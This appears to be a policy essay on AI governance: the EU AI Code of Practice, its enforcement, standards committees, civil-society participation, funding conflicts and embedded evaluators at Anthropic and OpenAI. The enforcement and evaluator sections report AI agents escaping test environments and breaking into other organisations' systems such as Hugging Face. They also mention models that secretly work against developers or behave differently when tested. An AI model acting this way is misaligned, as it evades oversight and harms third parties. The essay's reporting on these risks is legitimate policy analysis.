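Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejected the complaint, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Google had made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

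Google was right about the numbers, but an organisation that can only vote on questions has much less influence than one that talks to the chairs. Regnier's statement about the same channels is hard to reconcile with workshops that were open only to providers. A decent argument for holding them is that developers know what is technically feasible and may not want to discuss security in front of hundreds of strangers. Publishing minutes would have met most of the objection. The campaigners' sources said the organisers had promised minutes to the other participants but never sent them.

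The problem seems to have continued to the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Nemitz and Oueslati objected that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access to the last stage of drafting, after the other participants had sent in their final comments.

### One provision through four versions

The chairs published three drafts before the final Code. The provision on large-scale illegal discrimination is a good one to trace through the drafts, because company documents show what two developers asked for. A model could cause such discrimination if, for instance, thousands of employers used it to sort job applications and it marked down applicants from one ethnic group.

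| Version | Date | Treatment of large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks |
| Second draft | December 2024 | Still on the list, beside a new and weaker list of "additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Moved to the weaker list |
| Final Code | July 2025 | Not one of four risks that every signatory must assess, but covered by a broader duty to look for risks to fundamental rights |

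After the second draft, Google and Microsoft each asked EU governments, in a confidential paper, for discrimination to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained both papers and found the request worded identically in each. The third draft made this change, requiring a developer to examine discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". The developer itself would decide whether it met these conditions.

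Civil-society groups protested in a joint letter, which the Center for Democracy and Technology and 5Rights, a children's-rights charity, both published. The companies argued that the businesses that build products on a model are better placed to deal with such risks because they know how people will use it. The groups answered that the AI Act requires model developers to assess every systemic risk throughout a model's life, whatever duties other businesses have. They added that an engineering consortium had already listed hazards for general-purpose models, so identifying them was practical (5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025)). Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also wrote to the Commission.

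The final Code is a compromise. Every signatory with an advanced model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks in five areas, one of which is fundamental rights. Civil society groups recovered some of what they had lost in March, but a developer can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination.

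This is better evidence of industry influence than anything known about the NSCAI or the Homeland Security board, because both the request and the change are documented. It does not prove capture as Wei and colleagues define it. The chairs may have had their own reason for the change, since the act defines a systemic risk as one specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and much simpler software can also discriminate. But the companies' argument has since become weaker, because lawmakers have postponed the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, which would have caught much discrimination in finished products.

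A participant from a non-profit said that the companies' resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Early drafts would have made developers carry out copyright checks on datasets they got from others. Under the third draft, developers had only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about those datasets, and the final Code omitted the measure. The final Code did restore a duty, weakened in the third draft, to forbid copyright-infringing uses in a model's terms of service.

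The companies had bargaining power because nobody could make them sign. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one civil-society participant said. Meta's chief lobbyist had announced that the company would not sign unless the text changed significantly. The American government added to the pressure in April 2025 with a letter opposing the Code.

### Who signed and what they got

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews (2025). TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and that no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories.

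About 26 companies signed the code at the start, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, according to Kroet (2025). Anthropic also signed. A later European Commission list has 21 names. Several small organisations that had signed are missing from it, but all the large developers that had signed are still there.

Signatories can use the Code to show that they obey the act, and the Commission promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that observers also expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. But signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies, according to *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The AI Office can still investigate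 signatories.

Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. The civil-society groups that commented on the drafts are not signatories, so they have no obvious role in it.

The Code has also proved difficult to correct. A member of the European Parliament complained that it sometimes exempts developers from recording the energy they use to build a model, although the act requires this record. The Commission replied that it could only accept or reject the Code as a whole. In February 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain that position, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the Commission is right, neither the Parliament nor the public has an easy way to get a single mistake fixed.

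### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk and have a model taken off the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

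The AI Omnibus, a change in the law that year, left these powers in place. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, had found the office's approach very cooperative until then. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reported that more than 30 providers received requests. Some concerned the security of advanced models, while others were about copyright and went mainly to companies that had stayed away from voluntary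 talks with the office.

By then, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. In September Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged these insufficient and used its formal powers to ask for more, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The questions to leading providers covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape, the use of outside evaluators, and how companies monitor what people do with their models.

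In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not fined anyone or restricted a model.

Lawyers dispute whether the act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and the models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks. The Commission has a reasonable argument, because the duty to reduce systemic risks would mean little if it began only when a model went on sale. But if the companies win, the Code's safety chapter may have no legal force during testing, when several models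 have already done damage.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, but they are the first companies to face formal investigations under the act. Signing might still reduce a fine. Staffing is a bigger worry. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect, or about one for each provider that received a request. Britain's institute has hundreds of staff but no such powers.

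The public has a small part in enforcement. Anyone can file a complaint with the AI Office, and people who work with a developer can report it through a confidential whistleblower tool. But public-interest groups cannot bring a case themselves, though tripartism would let them.

### The committees that write technical standards

Private committees are writing another set of detailed rules under the AI Act, for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to produce technical standards, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its standards will carry more legal weight than the Code because, once the EU officially recognises a standard, authorities have to presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law it covers.

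Corporate influence is also more direct in JTC 21, because its members write the text themselves, with no independent chairs in between. In January 2025 the campaigners who later investigated the Code published a count of the committee's 143 members. Companies and consultancies accounted for 55%, or about 79 people, and civil society for 9%, or about 13. The rest came mostly from universities, governments and standards bodies. The campaigners had to compile the count from public profiles and similar sources, so the exact shares are uncertain, but an error of a few people would not change the overall balance.

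There is no equally clear breakdown of the Code's participants, so a precise comparison is impossible. Joining the Code's working groups took an application and some time online, while standards work takes years of technical meetings, and experts usually depend on an employer to pay for their time. A company that sells AI has a reason to pay, but a charity has to find the money elsewhere.

The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into the standards work in September 2025, after an organisation complained of secrecy and imbalance. MLex's *EU’s AI standards development process under probe by ombudswoman* (2025) reported that her questions to the Commission included the composition of the group preparing the standards. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reported that the inquiry was still open when she later listed her office's work on AI.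 The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the committee more time to finish, and would also give the Commission time to pay for more civil-society experts to attend.

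## Ethics organisations inside and outside joint bodies

An ethics organisation that takes a seat on a joint body, or on a committee like the one writing Europe's AI standards, can learn of plans early and argue over a text before it is final. But the organisers can also point to its presence as a sign that critics had their say.

Access Now, an international digital-rights group, joined a partnership with AI companies and left after about a year. A co-founder of the AI Now Institute stayed on a New York City task force until it finished, and the institute then published its own history of the task force. In Canada, civil-society groups refused to take part in a government consultation and held their own.

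### Joining, then leaving: the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. The founders promised money and research staff, and said they would share leadership with outsiders. No government belonged to the Partnership, so it was not quite a joint body, and nobody in it could compel a company to do anything.

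The first full board had equal numbers of company representatives and outsiders. The outsiders in 2017 included a leader of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an official of the MacArthur Foundation and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, then a small non-profit. Within a few years OpenAI was one of the companies that most needed watching, and Amodei ran another. A board that checks its members' independence only when it appoints them can therefore lose its balance even if its membership stays the same.

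By 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human-rights groups, according to abangtechco's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). These groups had less influence than their share of the membership would imply, because the founding companies had board seats and supplied much of the money.

The Partnership took a firmer position on some products than on others. In 2019 it set out ten requirements for software, sold mainly to courts, that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and opposed using such software alone to decide whom to jail. In 2020 it published a guide to facial recognition, which three of its founders, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, all sold, but took no position on whether it should be used. The founders' interests could explain the difference, but two publications are too few to prove it.

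When it joined, Access Now wrote that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to follow. It already had a staff member on the European Union's expert group, which had given up its "red lines". In October 2020 it resigned from the Partnership. In its letter, Access Now gave these reasons:

- civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership;
- the Partnership had not changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically;
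- members disagreed so much that the resulting publications were of little use to a group that wanted bans on some technologies, including facial recognition for mass surveillance.

The second complaint is the most serious, because Access Now had joined to change companies' conduct. The third is less serious, because a body that includes both sellers of facial recognition and people who want it banned cannot recommend a ban unless one side gives way, and Access Now knew who the other members were. The complaints also reflect only one group's experience over one year, and dozens of other non-profits stayed.

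Companies did restrict their sales of facial recognition that year, but the pressure seems to have come from elsewhere. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police. Researchers and campaigners had been documenting the technology's errors for years.

Access Now's resignation had little effect on the Partnership, because it was only one member in a hundred. The Partnership continued to issue voluntary guidance, and in 2023 it published a framework for AI-generated media, which OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC supported, and advice on how to release large AI models safely. Access Now also lost little by leaving, because membership had given it no right to inspect companies' products or files.

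### Joining, then dissenting: New York's task force

The New York task force was supposed to oversee the city government, whose agencies used automated systems to help assign school places, detect fraud and direct police patrols. In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the city council's technology committee, proposed making agencies publish the source code of such systems. City officials objected that this would create security risks and help people cheat.

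Richardson (2019), in *Confronting Black Boxes*, traces what happened to the proposal. A later draft would have had the mayor publish a list of all the systems and their purposes. By December, negotiators had removed every disclosure requirement. The council voted 47–0 for what was left, a task force with 18 months to recommend:

- which systems the city's rules should cover;
- how people could get an explanation of a decision that affected them;
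- how the city could find out whether a system discriminated;
- what it should do for those harmed;
- how it should tell the public about each system;
- whether it could archive old systems and their data.

Mayor Bill de Blasio picked the task force's members, who included city officials, academics and advocates, in May 2018. One member, AI Now co-founder Meredith Whittaker, worked at Google for most of the task force's life. Another, Solon Barocas, worked at both Cornell University and Microsoft. The main conflict of interest, however, came from the city government rather than the technology companies, because the officials who ran the task force answered to the mayor, as did many of the agencies it was supposed to examine.

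Members asked repeatedly which systems the agencies used. At a council hearing in April 2019, almost a year after the members were appointed, one of the chairs revealed that the city had no plans to give them or the public a list. The chairs also admitted that the task force had not examined any New York system and had not agreed on what counted as an automated decision system. Barocas and another member, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, testified at the same hearing.

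The definition was difficult because a broad one could cover any spreadsheet that helps an official decide something. But if the members had had real cases, they could have tested a definition against them. A week later AI Now published its own chart of known systems, based on news reports and public documents. So task force members were relying on sources open to anyone, whereas EPIC, which had no seat on the NSCAI, obtained that commission's internal records by suing.

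Public participation was also limited. The organisers held two evening forums in Manhattan and ended the public's part of the first one half an hour early, after people began asking about public education and access. They held three community meetings that summer without announcing them on the task force's website.

The task force's final report came out in November 2019. According to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, it offered no quick answers on fairness and accountability, or even on how to define the systems. One of its main recommendations was a central office to guide agencies, and de Blasio responded by creating the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. A city spokesperson said the officer would help make the use of algorithms "fair, equitable, and transparent" (Nextgov, *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts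 Warn*, 2019).

Whittaker said that the report "could have been written without a task force" and that the new office would have very little authority, according to WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force*. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a local privacy group, pointed out in its *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) that the officer had no budget yet and no guarantee of receiving a full list of systems.

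AI Now published its alternative, *Confronting Black Boxes*, on 4 December. It called this a "shadow report", a term for a non-governmental review of an official report. However, the contributors wrote most of it before they could see the city's text. They reconstructed the negotiations and meetings month by month and collected letters and transcripts that were hard to find. They also made recommendations for particular city agencies and for other governments planning a task force. The ACLU and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund endorsed the report.

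The contributors were campaigners with a grievance and had little reason to present the city's side generously. But the central facts come from the chairs' public testimony, so anyone can check them. The account is also useful to other governments because it shows where the task force lost access to information.

A week after the official report, the technology committee's new chair, Peter Koo, introduced a bill to make agencies report every year on the automated systems they used. A version became law in 2022, giving the city something close to the list that negotiators had removed in 2017. The shadow report was not solely responsible, since it came out after Koo introduced his bill, but AI Now and its allies had been pressing the council about the missing list since the spring.

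### Staying out: Canada's "national sprint"

In September 2025 Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, appointed a task force to help write a new national AI strategy. Members had 30 days to consult their networks and make recommendations, and the public had the same 30 days to answer a questionnaire. The table groups the 28 members by the main position given in the Government of Canada's *AI Strategy Task Force*.

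| Main position | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 12 |
| Universities, including one student | 8 |
| Business groups and start-up programmes | 3 |
| Others: a union, a think tank, a First Nations technology council, an education charity and an AI safety non-profit | 5 |

The government accurately described the group as drawn from industry, academia and civil society, but no member worked for a human-rights or civil-liberties organisation. One of the four people assigned to safety and public trust was Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of large AI models. The federal government had promised up to C$240 million towards Cohere's computing power the year before, so it was asking an executive of a company it subsidised how to make AI companies trustworthy. Taylor Owen, a scholar of media and democracy, was also one of the four and argued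 for stronger protection of citizens in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* (Owen, 2026). Because he wrote his own report, he did not have to agree on a text with officials, as the New York members did, but the government was also free to ignore his advice.

Human-rights groups, academics and advocates objected in an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025). They wanted the deadline moved to February 2026, a more representative task force and an unbiased questionnaire. They also refused to take part, because they believed the government had already made up its mind. They wrote that they had "had enough". Many had gone through a similar consultation on an earlier AI bill, which died when Parliament was prorogued.

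Some of these complaints are easy to verify. Only three of the 26 questions concerned safety and public trust, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CJME. Thirty days is also very little time for a small charity whose staff have other work. But *Canada's Next Chapter in AI*, whose signatories included members of civil society and Indigenous communities, commended the government for acting quickly and encouraged it to include more people.

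Solomon's spokesman, Peter Wall, replied that the consultation was "broad and multi-channel". Besides the questionnaire and what he called an "independent" task force, officials had held roundtables and talked to civil-society groups and unions. The government adopted none of the letter's three demands. More than 11,000 people and organisations answered the questionnaire, and officials used an AI system to translate and summarise the comments, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy* (2025).

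The critics launched the People's Consultation on AI in January 2026. They published guides for people with different levels of knowledge and encouraged communities to hold their own discussions. On 30 March they sent the government 65 submissions, some from groups (Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*). The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for compulsory human-rights assessments of government AI systems. Several contributors mentioned a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the perpetrator's ChatGPT account over violent activity but had not told the police.

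In a covering letter that Marita (2026) forwarded to a mailing list, technology lawyer Cynthia Khoo wrote that these groups' views were missing from the official consultation because of protest and "lack of capacity". The open letter had 275 signatories by then. The small number of submissions probably reflects the same lack of capacity, since organising a national consultation takes far more work than answering one.

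Despite the boycott, the government still heard that people were worried. Members of the public made up just over half of those who answered the official questionnaire, and business representatives 19%, according to the government's summary, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* reported that the results showed deep scepticism about AI. The official process was thus less biased in its results than in its design. But the boycott did remove detailed argument from human rights specialists, which ordinary respondents could not easily supply.

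In June 2026 the government published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026). Solomon's foreword credits the task force and the 11,000 submissions, but not the People's Consultation. The government promised C$50 million for its AI safety institute and a voluntary certificate for trustworthy AI products, but planned no law specifically on AI. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, supported dropping a European-style AI act but criticised the lack of clear transparency rules. In *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026), he also complained of a disconnect between what the government had heard and what it reported.

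Some later measures are closer to what the critics wanted. A bill introduced that month, C-34, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have procedures for users at risk of suicide or violence (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026)). The Tumbler Ridge shooting was a national scandal, so the bill might well have included those procedures without the People's Consultation. In July the Government of Canada (2026) opened a two-month consultation on AI transparency, twice as long as the sprint.

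Unions got more, including a representative on the task force. Solomon met more than a dozen of them the following spring, and his office then promised an AI and Labour Advisory Council as a "standing consultation mechanism", according to BetaKit's *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says*. Unions have large memberships and can disrupt AI adoption at work, so Solomon had reasons to court them regardless of what they did about the sprint. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's warning that tripartism fails when the third party has no base of power. In October the prime minister created another advisory council, whose members include Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *Regulatory Markets* (Dino, 2026, *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation*).

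### Choosing between a seat and a boycott

Whittaker's seat gave AI Now first-hand knowledge of how officials withheld information, which neither Access Now nor the Canadian groups had. The institute could use this knowledge because members were free to criticise the city in public. A confidentiality agreement, such as one that might cover unreleased AI models, would have made the seat much less useful to the public.

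An ethics organisation therefore has the most bargaining power before it agrees to join. It can ask in writing for the documents it will need, the right to publish a dissent and a date by which it will see a draft. If the organisers refuse, it has a specific reason to stay out, which is more persuasive than a general suspicion that they have already decided the outcome. A boycott works better when the organisers need the group's approval. Canada's government could still point to 11,000 responses without these critics, and the Partnership on AI still had dozens of other non-profits.

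### Corporate donations and non-profits' comments

None of these options protects the public if a group's donors influence what it is willing to say. The best evidence comes from American rule-making outside AI. Before federal agencies issue a rule, they normally have to publish a draft and consider comments from anyone. Officials may give extra weight to an argument when a company and a charity make it separately, because the two seem to have different interests.

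In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), the economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and colleagues tested whether the two really are separate. They combined comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with records of grants from large companies' charitable foundations. They then used software to compare the vocabulary of the comments, so that two comments scored as similar if they used related words. They found three patterns:

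- Shortly after a company gave to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company.
- When both commented, the non-profit's text was closer to the company's than the texts of other non-profits commenting on that rule.
- When a company's recent grantees had also commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to the company's comment.

A lasting similarity of views would not explain the timing in the first pattern, where a non-profit joined in just after a grant. But companies might give money to sympathetic groups when an important rule is coming, so that the groups can afford to comment. The groups would then be expressing their sincere views, and the money would only help them do so. Officials who didn't know about the grant could still be misled into taking the comment for independent support.

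The third pattern is weaker evidence of influence on the rules themselves, because an agency may discuss a comment at length to reject it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

The paper also does not estimate how many non-profits changed their views for money. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), an earlier paper by four of the same economists, gives some idea of the scale. It found that corporate foundations gave more to charities in a politician's district when that politician joined a committee important to the company, and estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving might be politically motivated. That would be two and a half times what companies' political action committees gave to candidates each year.

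### Who funds AI ethics and safety groups

Few AI ethics groups have enough paying members to support them, so most depend on foundations. Several of the largest funders made their money in technology or have ties to AI companies.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has been one of the biggest funders of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its director at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined Anthropic in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round and also gives to many safety groups.

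Financial ties between AI companies and the groups that scrutinise them are likely to grow. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of that goes to AI safety, the budgets of groups that are supposed to watch Anthropic will depend partly on its share price. In December 2025 OpenAI's foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 American non-profits, mostly for community work. Few of these groups spent their time criticising OpenAI, but the grants may make some of them hesitant to do so.

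Some money also comes from funders with weaker ties to AI developers. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, promised $500 million over five years to make AI serve people and communities. One of them, Omidyar Network, was also founded with a technology fortune, made from the auction site eBay.

A funder's investments do not determine what its grantees say. Tallinn helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The pause would have delayed Anthropic as well as its competitors. Whittaker was a Google employee when she pressed New York for information. The more likely danger is that groups avoid certain subjects and that funders choose which groups grow. A foundation worried about AI escaping human control may finance 20 organisations that work on this and none that works on hiring discrimination.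 All 20 could be honest, yet an official who consulted them would get a distorted picture of what the public cares about.

Open conflict between a donor and a grantee is rarer. In 2017 New America, a Washington think tank, parted with its antitrust team two months after the team's head, Barry Lynn, praised a European fine against Google. The think tank had received millions of dollars from Google and Eric Schmidt. New America's president denied that Google had any part in the decision and blamed Lynn's conduct towards colleagues. Whatever the reason, other researchers with corporate donors could see the risk of criticising them.

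Critics who avoid company money can face legal pressure instead. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, asking about their funding, among other things. OpenAI was in a legal dispute with Elon Musk and said it wanted to know whether he was backing them. Asking about hidden donors was reasonable in itself, but a small charity may have to spend much of its budget on lawyers to respond.

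A cheaper option would be for agencies and joint bodies to require every participant, including charities, to name any funder with a stake in the matter. American law does not reliably require such disclosure. Private foundations have to list their grants publicly, but most public charities can keep their donors' names private, and companies can give to them directly instead of through a foundation.

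### What non-profits contribute to AI rules

Non-profits supply useful material to AI regulators. In the public comments that Tran and colleagues examined, civil-society groups cited research, law, government documents and websites each at least twice as often as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities mostly cited research, while civil-society groups drew on every kind of source. Regulators probably welcome such material, since former Environmental Protection Agency officials told other researchers that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

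Tran and colleagues call these groups "honest brokers", meaning advisers who widen the choices before policymakers. Their data do not establish this, because they counted sources without examining how each comment used them, and a campaigner can cite 50 papers that all support one policy. They found that 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all citations of a commenter's own work. Thirteen of the 38 were civil-society organisations and ten were businesses. An official who reads several comments from one of these commenters may be seeing the same in-house research each time.

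The study did not cover donations. Nobody appears to have repeated the *Hall of Mirrors* comparison for AI, although most of these comments and many foundations' grants are public. Matching the comments to the grants would show whether groups funded by AI companies or their investors move closer to their donors' positions after a grant.

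## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

Outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access to models and records that only the companies have, and this access is harder to replace than a donation. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began having some evaluators work in their offices. These "embedded" evaluators see models that are still in training and talk to staff. They have no legal powers and are there at the company's invitation.

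### From testing a product to watching its development

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In this older arrangement, an evaluator receives a model shortly before release, tests it for dangerous skills such as hacking, and writes up the results. METR, a non-profit based in Berkeley, California, has done much of this work, as has Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers.

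Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough:

- companies use models internally long before releasing them, so a model can do damage before an outsider tests it;
- much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model;
- models can sometimes tell that they are in a test, and may behave differently when they can.

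The article argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research wants to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this argument. But the facts support the argument, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal OpenAI test environment.

METR gained access in stages. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review of the company's safety claims. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined several companies' most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a single product, but the companies decided which of their secrets it could publish.

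### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic announced the first team a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

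Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. They include SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, the British AI company in which Ian Hogarth sold his shares when he joined the government's taskforce, leads Accenture's part of the work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

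Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, which also has the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the fee. Its more serious conflict of interest is that it sells other businesses help with adopting AI, and a damning report on Claude could make that service harder to sell.

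Anthropic wrote that the money should come from a shared pool or from government, but that neither source existed yet. Economists have tested such a pool with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise on 12 September. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and described the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their inner workings.

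The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through its training.

| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Payment | Publication | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Employee-like, for six staff | METR does not charge AI companies for evaluations | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions | Anthropic can withdraw access |
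| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records, for six staff | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | After four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | As at Anthropic | OpenAI can redact secrets and request delays | When the assessment is complete |
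| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | After six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Finding and fixing problems during training | The internal workings of models | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | Unclear |

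In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports his argument, stating that the organisation's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. The pilot was due to start in early December, and the two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in 2027.

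The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction. A main reason to embed evaluators is that a model can be dangerous before its release. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but the public will see results only for models already on sale. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the executives will see them. Transluce can also take disputes straight to that committee and tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

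Apollo Research cannot publish something an employee said in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a manager cut a safety test short to meet a deadline, Apollo Research cannot publish this if no document records the decision and OpenAI refuses to confirm it. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also blocks publication of some information that only someone inside the company would hear.

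If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can at least report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Without it, readers could not tell whether the evaluator found no problem or had no chance to investigate.

Goodfire's agreement looks least like oversight. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025. The work could still make models safer, but outsiders should not treat it as an independent check.

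### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's best-known review came out five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, but it did not rely on embedded access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication.

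Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that the company's models probably lack strong skills for acting in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if it existed. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

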